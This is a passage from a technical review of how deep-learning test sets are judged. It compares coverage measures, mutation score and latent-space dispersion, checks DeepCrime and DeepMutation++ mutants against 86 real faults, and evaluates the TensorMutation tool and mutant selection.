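Software researchers ran into the size problem long before deep learning. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) studied real faults in large C and Java programs and found a weak correlation between mutation score and fault detection after controlling for test suite size. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues cite this study among their evidence that mutants and faults are strongly associated in ordinary software. That is a generous reading, although the study did find that the suites with the highest mutation scores detected significantly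 more faults than random suites of the same size.

One argument against holding size fixed is that a programmer who wants a higher mutation score writes more tests, so a larger suite may be part of how the criterion helps. That argument does not support TEASMA's correlations, because the images were sampled at random, not added to kill mutants.

Size also matters in practice. Labeling 2,000 images would find more faults than labeling 1,000, but a team that can label only 1,000 has to decide which ones to choose. Only a comparison between sets of equal size can show whether a score helps with that decision.

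### Coverage at fixed sizes

Aghababaeyan and colleagues made this comparison for coverage, using six combinations of a model and an image dataset (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 or SVHN). For each combination, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes (100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000 images) and calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the number of fault clusters found. They therefore tested each measure for a significant positive correlation 30 times.

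| Measure | What it is based on | Significant positive correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Neurons activated above a threshold | 2 of 30 |
| k-multisection coverage | Sections of each neuron's output range that the test set reaches | 5 of 30 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Neurons with outputs outside their expected range | 2 of 30 |
| Strong activation coverage | Neurons with outputs above their expected range | 2 of 30 |
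| Top-k coverage | Neurons that are among the most active in their layer | 4 of 30 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood | Range of unlikely activation patterns | 3 of 30 |
| Surprise coverage, distance | Range of distances from training patterns | 0 of 30 |
| Standard deviation | Spread of the images' features | 10 of 30 |
| Geometric diversity | Volume that the images' features span | 30 of 30 |

A measure with no true correlation would produce about one significant positive result in 30 comparisons by chance. With only 60 test sets per comparison, a weak correlation can easily fail to reach significance, but a measure with a true correlation of 0.2 in every comparison should still have reached it about ten times. None of the coverage measures came close to ten.

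Distance-based surprise coverage had a rank correlation with detected faults of at least 0.99 on every TEASMA model, where sample sizes varied, but no significant positive correlation in 30 attempts at fixed sizes. The studies estimate faults the same way. They differ in other ways, such as TEASMA computing its correlations on training images, but the variation in sample size is by far the most likely reason for such a large gap.

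Geometric diversity did best. It is the squared volume of the shape spanned by the images' VGG-16 feature vectors. Two vectors of length 1 give 1 if they are at right angles and 0.25 if they are 30 degrees apart, and two identical images give 0. Computing it requires neither the model being tested nor that model's training data.

Its correlations were consistent but modest. On the two MNIST models they ranged from 0.26 to 0.39, which leaves most of the difference between test sets unexplained. The comparison may also favour it, because the fault clusters come from the same VGG-16 features it uses. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also checked whether a varied test set might simply cover more clusters of every kind. They clustered the whole test sets of two models, including correctly classified images, and found that sets covering more of these general clusters did not contain more faults.

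TEASMA tested mutation score with test sets of different sizes pooled together. Aghababaeyan and colleagues held size fixed, but they tested coverage and did not include mutation score. Neither study shows whether mutation score can pick the better of two equally large test sets. Jahangirova and Tonella's easy and difficult sets were equal in size, but they defined difficulty by the model's errors and confidence, without estimating faults. TEASMA already drew and scored 300 samples of each size, so the missing comparison only requires calculating the correlation within each size.

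### A cheaper stand-in for mutation score

If mutation score is hard to validate, a measure whose main support is its agreement with mutation score is on weaker ground still. Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, propose such a measure to avoid the cost of training mutants. For every image, they record the outputs of the network's last layer before it turns them into probabilities. The centre of a class is the average of these outputs over the training images of that class. Latent space class dispersion is the average distance of the test images from the centre of their correct class. With $N$ classes, test images $T_i$ in class $i$, outputs $v(t)$ and centres $c_i$,

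$$\text{LSCD}(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{t \in T_i}\lVert v(t)-c_i\rVert.$$

On MNIST, the ordinary test set had a dispersion of 25.3, almost the same as the training set's 25.1. Vekariya and colleagues also generated thousands of difficult images by adding effects such as fog and blur until the model gave a wrong answer. These images had a dispersion of about 57.

They then trained 129 mutants of three classifiers, for handwritten digits, house numbers and German traffic signs, using 15 kinds of fault from the taxonomy behind DeepCrime. Across the mutants, dispersion had an average correlation of 0.87 with mutation score, compared with 0.25 for distance-based surprise coverage. Dispersion was also about 36 times faster to compute than surprise coverage.

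In this experiment, each mutant's mutation score was the share of inputs on which it and the original model disagreed. Averaging these scores over the mutants gives the formula that had no correlation with faults in TEASMA.

Mutation score also gives almost the same information as accuracy when the original model is nearly always right. The traffic-sign model is right on 99.71% of its test images. If a mutant is right on 90%, the two must disagree on between 9.71% and 10.29% of the images, so the mutation score is almost the same as the mutant's 10% error rate. Accuracy had an average correlation of −0.95 with mutation score, a stronger correlation than dispersion had. Dispersion measures how far images lie from their correct class, so it should also rise as a model gets worse. All three measures probably reflect how badly each mutant was damaged.

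A test adequacy criterion should compare test sets on one model, but most of the variation here comes from comparing damaged models.

Even a genuine correlation with mutation score would not guarantee one with faults. Let $r_{LM}$ be the correlation between dispersion and mutation score, and $r_{MF}$ the correlation between mutation score and faults. The correlation between dispersion and faults can be as low as

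$$r_{LM}\,r_{MF} - \sqrt{(1-r_{LM}^2)(1-r_{MF}^2)}.$$

With $r_{LM} = 0.87$ and $r_{MF} = 0.5$, the lowest possible correlation between dispersion and faults is about 0.01. Mutation score could therefore predict faults fairly well, and dispersion could agree closely with mutation score, even if dispersion were almost uncorrelated with faults. Vekariya and colleagues did not check their measure against estimated faults in the models under test.

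### What a coverage measure should guarantee

Like the average score, dispersion can fall when a tester adds easy images to a test set. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found a similar flaw in Neural Coverage, a newer coverage measure that Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023.

Neural Coverage is meant to improve on neuron coverage by dropping the threshold. It measures how much the neuron outputs in each layer vary, individually and together, over the whole test set. For a layer of $m$ neurons, it adds up the absolute values of all the variances and covariances and divides the sum by $m^2$. The coverage is the total over all layers. Its designers listed eight requirements for a good coverage measure, such as using continuous outputs and needing no settings, and only Neural Coverage meets them all.

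Kim and colleagues argue that the list leaves out three more basic properties: adding a test should never lower the coverage, the order of the tests should not matter, and the coverage should have a known maximum so that a tester can tell when to stop. Neural Coverage has no maximum, and it can fall when tests are added. For example, if two inputs give a single neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

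The designers fixed this by keeping a new input only if it raises the coverage, but the result then depends on the order of the inputs. If 10 and −10 come first, the coverage is 100, and adding 5 and −5 has no effect. If 5 and −5 come first, the coverage is 25 and rises to 62.5 when 10 and −10 are added. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the coverage by up to 10.42%.

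They also object that Yuan and colleagues, when comparing coverage measures, assumed that a more diverse test set must have higher coverage and marked down any measure that did not show this. Coverage and diversity are different properties, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that they mostly did not correlate. Only 13 of 175 comparisons between geometric diversity and seven coverage measures showed a significant positive correlation.

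Neuron coverage, surprise coverage, and the any-input and class versions of the mutation score avoid the flaws in Neural Coverage's formula because they count how many fixed targets a test set reaches. But a score that never falls when a test set grows will tend to rise with size, as the number of detected faults does. So the better a measure satisfies the first of Kim and colleagues' properties, the less we can learn about it from its correlation with detected faults across test sets of different sizes.

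## Mutants compared with 86 real faults

TEASMA estimated a model's faults by grouping its wrong answers. A more direct test is to check whether mutants fail on the same inputs as programs containing faults that developers made and later fixed. Ahmed and colleagues were the first to do this for deep learning, in December 2025, using DeepCrime for pre-training mutations and DeepMutation++ for post-training ones. DeepCrime's mutants resembled the real faults more closely, but the study does not show how much of that advantage comes from the faults DeepCrime injects and how much from the retraining.

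### The faults and the mutants

The comparison needs a faulty program, its fixed version and labelled data for both. Ahmed and colleagues could use 86 of the 221 faults listed in four public collections.

| Collection | Where the faults lie | Faults listed | Faults used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanML | Training data | 23 | 19 |
| DeepFD | Training program | 58 | 25 |
| DeepLocalize | Training program | 40 | 18 |
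| defect4ML | Training program | 100 | 24 |

DeepFD and DeepLocalize are debugging tools whose makers collected faults to test them on. CleanML comes from a study of data cleaning, and defect4ML is a general collection. The researchers left out faults that crash the program, occur in systems that predict a number, or lack test data. The most common problems among the 86 faults are badly chosen hyperparameters (34) and wrong activation functions (33). Many faults combine several problems, whereas DeepCrime injects one at a time.

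Both tools mutate the fixed program, so a mutant and a real fault are damaged versions of the same working system. CleanML has no definitive fixed versions, so the researchers applied every suitable cleaning method to the faulty data, trained the same small network on each result, and kept the version that performed best.

They trained each original, each faulty program and each DeepCrime mutant five times. DeepCrime's usual search produced a median of 153 mutants per fault. They ran DeepMutation++ on the trained originals in two configurations. Applying each operator five times at the default setting of 1% of weights or neurons gave a median of 30 mutants per fault. Applying each operator once at 1%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 100% gave a median of 16.

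### Coupling strength and behavioural similarity

The comparison starts from killing probabilities (the share of instance pairs in which the original classifies an input correctly and the mutant does not). Ahmed and colleagues calculated them for real faults in the same way, with the faulty program in place of the mutant. Each test input $t$ therefore has one probability for the mutant, $m_t$, and one for the fault, $f_t$. Two measures compare them over the whole test set:

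$$\text{coupling strength} = \frac{\sum_t \min(m_t, f_t)}{\sum_t m_t}, \qquad \text{behavioural similarity} = \frac{\sum_t \min(m_t, f_t)}{\sum_t \max(m_t, f_t)}.$$

Coupling strength is the part of the mutant's killing probability that the fault shares. Behavioural similarity also counts the failures that only the fault causes. Both run from 0 to 1, as in this example with three inputs:

| Input | Mutant | Fault | Smaller | Larger |
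|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The coupling strength is 1.0/1.4, or 0.71, and the similarity is 1.0/2.0, or 0.50.

A milder mutant can have stronger coupling. Halving the mutant's probabilities to 0.5, 0.2 and 0 raises the coupling to 1 but lowers the similarity to 0.44. The coupling rises because the fault's probability is now at least as high as the mutant's on every input. Similarity cannot exceed the smaller sum of probabilities divided by the larger, so a mild mutant cannot closely resemble a severe fault.

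### Results on the four collections

For each fault, Ahmed and colleagues calculated each method's median over all its mutants and compared the medians. The three numbers in each cell below are the numbers of faults for which DeepCrime, DeepMutation++ at its default setting and DeepMutation++ at varied settings, respectively, had the highest median.

| Collection | Highest median coupling | Highest median similarity |
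|---|---|---|
| CleanML | 15, 0, 4 | 14, 0, 5 |
| DeepFD | 15, 4, 6 | 20, 0, 5 |
| DeepLocalize | 8, 4, 6 | 13, 1, 4 |
| defect4ML | 18, 1, 5 | 17, 0, 7 |
| All | 56, 9, 21 | 64, 1, 21 |

Pre-training mutants had the highest median coupling for 65% of the faults and the highest median similarity for 74%. The clearest exception was on DeepLocalize, where one of the two post-training methods had the highest median coupling for ten of the 18 faults.

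A paired test over all 86 faults found a significant advantage for DeepCrime in every comparison (p < 0.001). The effect size was the rank-biserial correlation, which is calculated by ranking the faults by the size of the difference between the two methods, then subtracting the share of the total rank that favours the other method from the share that favours DeepCrime. For coupling, it was 0.76 against the default setting and 0.47 against the varied ones. For similarity, it was 0.85 and 0.62. At the lowest value, 0.47, 73% of the total rank favoured DeepCrime.

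Similarity was low in absolute terms, with medians of about 0.15 to 0.25 for DeepCrime's operators, while most of their coupling medians were above 0.5. Together, these figures suggest that the mutants were usually milder than the faults. For example, a mutant with a coupling of 0.55 and a similarity of 0.20 has less than half the fault's total killing probability.

Five training runs are also too few to measure similarity well. Suppose a mutant behaves exactly like a real fault, so that each fails on certain inputs with probability 0.2, while the original model is always right. Over five runs, the mutant and the fault will often fail a different number of times by chance, and their measured similarity would average only about 0.36. With twenty runs, it would average about 0.60. The low similarity figures therefore understate the resemblance, though by an unknown amount.

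Results were weaker for the data faults in CleanML. Similarity stayed below 0.4, whereas some mutants came close to 1 on faults in training programs. DeepCrime's lead over DeepMutation++ was also smaller. Ten of the 19 CleanML faults are duplicate records or missing values, and DeepCrime has no operator that simply repeats records or leaves single values blank.

For seven program faults, coupling and similarity were both close to zero, mostly because the task was too easy. Three of these faults share an artificial dataset in which 10,000 training examples contain only ones and 10,000 contain only zeros. Nearly every mutant gets every answer right, so there is nothing to compare with the fault. Two faults in models of Conway's Game of Life had values near 1. Ahmed and colleagues explain that every model reached perfect accuracy and that the fault showed up only in the loss. But a model that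 makes no mistakes has no kills under the definition above, so it is unclear what those two values measure.

### Which operators came closest

Eighteen of DeepCrime's operators applied to enough faults to be ranked. The operators that remove the validation set, change the batch size and remove a layer's biases had the highest median coupling, about 0.60. The best post-training operator, which blocks neurons, reached about 0.50. Operators that remove, add or duplicate whole layers ranked lowest.

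Ranking the operators by similarity gave a different order. Changing the dropout rate scored highest, at about 0.25, and changing the starting weights scored lowest among DeepCrime's operators, at about 0.15. DeepMutation++'s best operator, inverting neuron activations, scored 0.17 to 0.18. This is slightly higher than DeepCrime's weakest operator, so the paper overstates the result by concluding that the advantage holds for every pre-training operator.

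It is odd that the dropout and validation-set operators are at the top, because neither produced a killable mutant in DeepCrime's own experiments. *TensorMutation*, a later study by Ahmed and colleagues, found that removing the validation set left the weights unchanged in 13 of the 17 systems to which it applied.

### An uneven comparison

Some of the study's choices favoured pre-training mutants. When methods tied for the highest median, the researchers counted the fault for DeepCrime, reasoning that it more often produced exceptionally realistic mutants. If all seven faults with values near zero were ties of this kind, leaving them out would lower the shares from 65% to 62% and from 74% to 72%. This tie-breaking rule does not affect the paired tests. However, the counts also favoured post-training mutation by giving it two chances to come first.

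The argument from exceptional mutants is weak because DeepCrime made many more mutants than DeepMutation++. If 153 pre-training mutants and 16 post-training mutants had the same distribution of similarity, the most similar one would still be a pre-training mutant about 91% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues rely on such outliers again when they describe DeepMutation++'s advantage on most of the faults that favoured it as an artefact of using medians. Medians are the fairer measure when the groups differ this much in size.

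The tools also filtered their mutants in opposite directions. DeepMutation++ discarded any mutant with less than 90% of the original's accuracy. DeepCrime discarded mutants that were not measurably worse than the original. Among those that were worse, it discarded only the ones that failed on almost everything. If DeepCrime's significance test used the study's five runs, a mutant needed an effect size of about 1.46 to pass.

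This matters most for severe faults. Suppose the original is right on 99% of inputs and the faulty program on 60%. The fault's average killing probability is then at least 0.39. A post-training mutant that passes the filter is right on at least 89.1% of inputs, so its average killing probability is at most 0.109. Its similarity to the fault is therefore at most 0.28, whichever inputs it fails on. The filter cannot explain the difference in coupling in the same way, since milder mutants tend to score higher on coupling.

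The study used only one tool for each approach, so it cannot show that pre-training mutation is more realistic in general. A post-training tool with a looser filter, or with MuFF's finer control over the size of a change, might have done better.

### What retraining alone could explain

Real faults and DeepCrime's mutants both come from a new training run, while DeepMutation++'s mutants are made after training and keep the weights of the original they are compared with. When the same program is trained twice, the second model gets some inputs wrong that the first got right. A retrained mutant and a retrained faulty program may both fail on these inputs simply because they were retrained.

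The overlap could be large. Suppose a tester trains 15 copies of one unmutated program and treats five as the originals, five as the "fault" and five as the "mutant". Suppose also that some test inputs are unstable, so each copy has an even chance of getting any one of them right, and that every copy gets all the other inputs right. Over many inputs, the coupling between the "fault" and the "mutant" would be about 0.67 and their similarity about 0.51, although neither has a fault. Both figures are higher than the typical values for DeepCrime's mutants in the study.

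A post-training mutant would score much lower on similarity. If it changed only a tenth of the original model's correct answers on the unstable inputs, it would have a fifth as many kills as the hypothetical fault, so its similarity could not exceed 0.2. Real faults also cause failures of their own, so the effect of retraining must be smaller than in this example, especially when the fault is severe.

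Ahmed and colleagues report no control for this. They fixed the random seeds and repeated the training, but even when a faulty program starts from the same weights as the original, its weights change differently during training, and it may give different answers on unstable inputs. A proper control would train five more copies of each fixed program with new seeds and compare them with the real fault as if they were a mutant. That would take 430 training runs for all 86 faults, fewer than the 765 that DeepCrime's mutants needed for a typical single fault.

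The operator rankings give some reason to suspect that retraining matters. Most of DeepCrime's operators had similar coupling, even though they imitate different mistakes and the researchers applied them to a program regardless of its real fault. The researchers take this consistency as a sign that the advantage is systematic, but it would also be expected if much of the overlap came from retraining. The high rank of the operator that removes the validation set fits this explanation too, since that operator often produces a plain retrained copy. But DeepCrime's filter should have removed most such copies, so this is only weak evidence.

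Comparing DeepCrime's operators with one another would also help. If they succeed because they imitate real mistakes, changing the loss function should match a wrong loss function better than it matches a wrong batch size. The paper does not separate operators that imitate the fault from those that don't, and it leaves open whether the best ones succeed by resembling the fault or in some other way.

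As a different control, Ahmed and colleagues in *TensorMutation* made random changes to the trained weights, scaled to match the size of the changes their new tool predicts. On 12 real faults, the median similarity was 0.130 for DeepCrime, 0.117 for the random changes and 0.058 for DeepMutation++. The random changes imitate no fault and involve no retraining, so their closeness to DeepCrime suggests that the size of the damage accounts for much of DeepCrime's lead in similarity. The comparison does not show how much retraining contributes.

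### How real the real faults are

Usable faults are hard to find. To build defect4ML, Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2022), in *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems*, checked 1,777 bugs from GitHub and kept 62, and checked 1,296 from Stack Overflow and kept 38, about 3% of each. None of the 169 bugs they took from the public data behind the taxonomy that DeepCrime uses met their criteria.

The share of deep learning bugs that can be reproduced may be higher than the 3% that later papers cite. Morovati and colleagues rejected some bugs because the data or the list of required libraries was missing, but they rejected others because they had nothing to do with machine learning, needed a version of Python older than 3.6, or used a framework other than TensorFlow or Keras.

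A reproduced bug may run but still differ from the one the developer reported. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues examined five collections of faults and counted a fault as realistic if it met four conditions: the faulty code, the fix and the training data each matched the original report, and the data was realistic. Only 47 of 305 faults met all four. They then ran the faulty and fixed programs 20 times each. The table shows the three collections whose program faults were compared with mutants.

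| Collection | Checked | Met all four conditions | Reproduced | Stable over 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLocalize | 38 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| DeepFD | 36 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| defect4ML | 68 | 29 | 12 | 12 |

Therefore, at most 17 of the 67 program faults in the mutant study could have passed every check. The researchers did not examine CleanML because it has no pairs of faulty and correct data. For nine of the defect4ML faults, the faulty and fixed programs did not differ significantly in performance. Most of the kills for each of these faults may be due to retraining noise.

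One DeepFD fault shows that a collected fault can differ from the original bug. A developer's digit classifier was only 10% accurate because of a mistake in scaling the data, and correcting the mistake raised the accuracy to 95%. The "fixed" version in DeepFD also changes the activation functions in two layers and the batch size, which nobody in the original discussion had suggested. The 86 faults include a DeepFD fault with exactly this combination of changes. Comparing a mutant with this fault therefore means comparing it with a mixture of the developer's mistake and the collectors' edits.

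Researchers also disagree about which faults can be reproduced. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, an earlier attempt reproduced only nine of DeepFD's 58 faults, while the mutant study used 25.

The 86 faults are also not independent of each other. DeepFD took 34 of its faults from the same reports as DeepLocalize, and defect4ML took some from DeepLocalize too. Eleven faults in the mutant study have the same ID number in DeepFD and DeepLocalize, the same kind of data and the same number of layers, so they are probably separate reconstructions of the same bugs. This repetition does not threaten the overall result, because even if the 86 faults were equivalent to only 43 independent ones, the smallest of the four effects would have a p-value of about 0.008.

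Larger collections of real faults may soon be easier to build. *RepGen* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to write code reproducing a reported bug. It succeeded on 85 (80%) of 106 real deep learning bugs from 16 GitHub projects, compared with 60% for the best of 24 language model configurations without it. In a trial with 27 developers, it cut bug reproduction time by 57%. Comparing the bugs with mutants would also require the developer's fix and the original training data, which old reports often lack.

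### From coupled mutants to better test sets

When a mutant is strongly coupled to a real fault, inputs that kill the mutant tend to expose the fault too. An adequacy criterion must also give higher scores to test sets that find more faults.

Even when a mutant is perfectly coupled to a fault, the mutation score can be useless for judging whether a test set finds that fault. Suppose a fault makes the model fail on the same 40% of images every time, and a mutant always fails on 1% of images, all within that 40%. The coupling strength is 1, but the similarity is only 0.025. A random set of 20 images exposes the fault more than 99.99% of the time but kills the mutant only 18% of the time. Most test sets that find the fault would therefore score zero on this mutant, and adding images to kill it would not help because those sets already expose the fault.

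The study's moderate coupling and low similarity fit a milder form of this pattern. Mutants that are harder to kill than the real fault can still guide testers towards subtler faults, but the study includes no subtler faults to check this against. In *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski, Dapaah and Grabowski used the same 86 faults to select mutants and found that how hard a mutant is to kill is largely unrelated to how closely it resembles a real fault.

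The study also used one test set and one real fault per system, so it could not measure whether a higher mutation score goes with a higher fault detection rate. Just and colleagues compared test suites in their work on Java, and Ahmed and colleagues could do a similar check with the models they have already trained. They recorded each model's answer to every test input, so they could draw many test sets of equal size, calculate each one's mutation score, and see whether the sets with higher scores expose the real fault more often. Sets of only a few images would be best for severe faults, since nearly all larger sets would expose them.

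## TensorMutation and other ways to cut the cost

DeepCrime's mutants resembled real faults more closely than DeepMutation++'s did, but they took far longer to generate. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues found that generating mutants for LeNet-5 took over 123 hours with DeepCrime and under 49 minutes with DeepMutation++, a 150-fold difference. Even with the faster tool, their full comparison of mutation score and coverage took about 40 days of computing.

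The cost has several parts. Suppose a tester makes $|M|$ mutants with $n$ instances of each. If training one instance takes time $\tau$ and running one of the $|T|$ test inputs takes time $e$, then

$$\text{time} \approx |M| \times n \times (\tau + |T| \times e).$$

For DeepCrime, $n$ is usually 20 and $\tau$ can be hours, while DeepMutation++ can run with a single instance and a $\tau$ of almost zero. Closing a 150-fold gap just by making fewer mutants would mean giving up more than 99% of them, so reducing $\tau$ can save the most time. MuFF is about 61 times faster than DeepCrime because it avoids retraining, but its operators don't imitate any known faults. TensorMutation is designed to avoid retraining while keeping DeepCrime's faults.

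### Predicting what retraining would do

A fault in training changes the model's weights. If a developer sets the learning rate too low, for example, nearly every weight ends up with the wrong value. TensorMutation, which Ahmed and colleagues presented in November 2026, is a neural network that predicts these changes. Its input is a trained model and a description of the fault, such as a new learning rate. Adding the predicted changes to the model's weights produces a mutant in one step.

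The tool represents each model as a graph because the models differ in size, so their weights don't fit a list of fixed length. The graph has a node for every neuron and a directed edge for every connection. Each node has 21 numeric features, such as the neuron's bias, layer and activation function, and each edge has ten, including the weight.

A graph neural network applies the same calculation at every node, however many there are. In each of two rounds, a node combines its own numbers with messages from the neurons before and after it. The network then outputs a change for every bias and weight. The description of the fault enters as a code $z$, which rescales and shifts the internal numbers $h$ of every node:

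$$h' = \gamma(z) \odot h + \beta(z).$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned functions and $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication. If the fault is a wrong activation function, the tool also swaps the activation function.

### Matching neurons between models

TensorMutation learns from pairs of models, one trained normally and one trained with a DeepCrime fault. Subtracting the first model's weights from the second's gives the weight changes to predict, but only if the neurons are in the same order in both models. The order of hidden neurons is arbitrary. In the small network used earlier to explain MuFF, hidden neuron A had incoming weights 0.5, −1 and 2, and B had 1, 2 and −1. Swapping A and B, along with their outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's outputs. But subtracting the old first neuron's incoming weights from the new first neuron's gives 0.5, 3 and −3, which looks like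 a large change.

Ahmed and colleagues therefore trained both models in a pair from the same random seed, which gave them the same starting weights. This meant the researchers could not use DeepCrime's operator for changing those weights. They also confirmed that adding the true shift back to the original model reproduced the mutant's failures for all 3,637 pairs in the test data.

That check confirms that the neurons are matched correctly by position, but not that matched neurons do the same job. Two neurons that start out identical can take on different roles if, say, one model is trained with a different optimiser for many epochs. Part of the shift would then be due to chance, and no method could predict that part.

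### What the network learns

The pairs came from 71 programs, 46 from the collections of real faults and 25 from tutorials, books and public code. With 11 of DeepCrime's operators and five instances of each model, these programs produced 25,252 pairs. Ahmed and colleagues used 55 programs for training, seven for choosing the best version of the network and nine for testing.

During training, the tool applies its predicted shifts to the original model and runs the result on up to 512 inputs. It then adjusts itself to reduce the loss

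$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{kill}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{size}} + 0.1\,(1-\cos(\widehat{\Delta W}, \Delta W)) + 0.1\,(1-\cos(\widehat{\Delta b}, \Delta b)).$$

The first term measures how far the predicted mutant's class probabilities are from those of the retrained mutant. The second checks whether both mutants fail on the same inputs, among those the original classifies correctly. The third discourages needlessly large changes. The last two use the cosine to compare the directions of the predicted shifts in weights ($\widehat{\Delta W}$) and biases ($\widehat{\Delta b}$) with those of the true shifts, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

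To see whether the direction terms help, Ahmed and colleagues also trained a version without them. As a control, they replaced each predicted shift with random changes of the same overall size. The table gives medians for the nine test programs.

| Measure | Without direction terms | With direction terms |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to DeepCrime's mutant | 0.216 | 0.232 |
| Similarity for random changes of the same size | 0.190 | 0.126 |
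| Cosine with the true shift | 0.080 | 0.227 |
| Error relative to the true shift | 1.377 | 1.030 |

(Similarity is the behavioural similarity from the comparison with 86 real faults.) The direction terms improved the cosine and the error on all nine programs. A cosine of 0.227 is far above chance, since the cosine for a random direction among 10,000 weights would rarely exceed 0.03. Retraining with a fault therefore shifts the weights in a way the tool can partly predict, even for models new to it.

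The prediction is still weak. Leaving the weights unchanged would give an error of 1. If the true shift has length 1, and the predicted shift has length $r$ and cosine $c$ with the true one, the error is $\sqrt{1 + r^2 - 2rc}$. This is smallest when $r = c$, where it equals $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, or 0.974 for a cosine of 0.227. Even a perfectly scaled prediction with this cosine would remove less than 3% of the error.

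In behaviour, the full version beat its random control on only five of nine programs, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.652). Its mutants also did more damage than DeepCrime's, with a total killing probability typically 1.37 times as high, although their weight shifts were only about two thirds as large. Some of the predictable part of these shifts may also be simple shrinkage, since stopping training early or penalising large weights tends to leave a network with smaller weights. Ahmed and colleagues did not test a rule that just shrinks all the weights.

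### The 12 real faults

The more important test is whether the mutants behave like real faults. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 12 faults from systems that TensorMutation had not trained on. Its mutants had a median similarity to the real faults of 0.181, the highest of the four methods. The p-values below are adjusted for the three comparisons.

| Compared with | Its median similarity | TensorMutation better, worse, tied | Median difference | p-value |
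|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 | 9, 1, 2 | 0.112 | 0.018 |
| Random changes of the same size | 0.117 | 9, 1, 2 | 0.067 | 0.168 |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 | 8, 2, 2 | 0.018 | 0.322 |

Only the advantage over DeepMutation++ is significant. The two ties come from poor test sets, one with seven inputs and another with 200 inputs, only two of which are distinct.

TensorMutation scored higher than DeepCrime, which is surprising because it learned to imitate DeepCrime's mutants. It did so partly because most of the defect4ML faults are severe. On four of the five with enough failures to analyse, the real fault had roughly 4 to 120 times the total killing probability of DeepCrime's mutants, which limits how similar the two can be. TensorMutation tends to do too much damage, which helps it on these faults. On the six faults from the other collections, it was ahead of DeepCrime on four by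 at most 0.045 and behind on the two mildest.

The comparison with random changes matters most for the idea behind the tool. If random changes of the right size resemble real faults equally well, the size of the damage explains the result, and knowing what a wrong learning rate does to the weights adds nothing. The experiment did not settle whether they do. The random changes depend on TensorMutation's prediction for their size, but a tester could try several sizes instead.

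TensorMutation has the same win-loss record against the random changes as against DeepMutation++, but the p-value is much higher for the random changes. The test gives more weight to larger differences, and TensorMutation's one loss to the random changes is the largest difference (0.143 against 0.347). That loss is on a fault that caused only seven failures in total over five instances. Without that fault, TensorMutation would win all nine remaining comparisons and the adjusted p-value would be about 0.01. Dropping a fault after seeing the result isn't a fair test, but it shows how much the p-value depends on this one fault. A few dozen more faults would probably be enough to settle whether TensorMutation does better than the random changes.

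The lack of a significant difference from DeepCrime also doesn't show that the two tools are equally realistic, since twelve faults are too few to establish that. The similarity scores average over all of a tool's mutants, so they don't show whether a learning-rate mutant resembles a learning-rate fault.

Training the tool required 19,161 retrained mutants, over 40% more than DeepCrime's original experiment used on five systems. The tool therefore reduces total retraining only if testers reuse it on many models.

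### Choosing mutants by resistance and realism

DeepCrime itself becomes cheaper if the tester skips settings that seldom produce useful mutants. Ahmed and Makedonski rank settings by realism, meaning behavioural similarity to a real fault, and by resistance, meaning how hard a mutant is to kill. Let $p_m(t)$ be the killing probability of input $t$ for mutant $m$. Then

$$C_t = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} p_m(t), \qquad S_m = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} p_m(t),$$

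$$\text{resistance}(m) = (1-S_m)\left(1-\frac{\sum_t p_m(t)\,C_t}{\sum_t p_m(t)}\right).$$

$S_m$ is high if many inputs kill the mutant, and $C_t$ is high if an input kills many mutants. A mutant is resistant if few inputs kill it and those inputs kill few other mutants. A mutant that no input kills gets 0.

Suppose that of ten inputs, one kills a mutant with probability 0.8, another with probability 0.2 and the rest never do. $S_m$ is then 0.1. If $C_t$ is 0.5 for the first input and 0.25 for the second, the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45, and the resistance is (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.45), or about 0.50. If both inputs had a $C_t$ of only 0.1, the resistance would be 0.81.

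The formula gives a score close to 1 to a mutant that fails in one run out of five on a single input that rarely causes failures, even though the failure may be only retraining noise. This may help explain why the selection keeps the operator that removes the validation set, even though removing it often leaves the weights unchanged.

Ahmed and Makedonski grouped similar settings into 123 families. For example, deleting 8%, 12% or 15% of the training data belongs to one family. Using three collections of real faults, they kept the 51 families in which at least a quarter of the mutants were above the median for both resistance and realism. On the fourth collection, defect4ML, this cut the number of mutants by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194. Median resistance and realism hardly changed, and the share of mutants above the median on both rose from 22.1% to 26.6%.

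Those shares mean that the selection kept about 580 of some 1,090 mutants that were good on both counts. It lost 47% of the good ones and 58% of the others, whereas deleting mutants at random would have lost about 56% of each. The selection is better than chance, but most of the saving comes from having fewer mutants. It also drops the operator that changes the number of epochs, although a wrong number of epochs is one of five kinds of mistake that together make up nearly three quarters of the fault types in DeepFD. Ahmed and Makedonski did not check whether the smaller set of mutants ranks test sets in the same order as the full one.

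If time falls in proportion to the number of mutants, DeepCrime's 123 hours on LeNet-5 would become about 55.

### Clustering neurons and mutants

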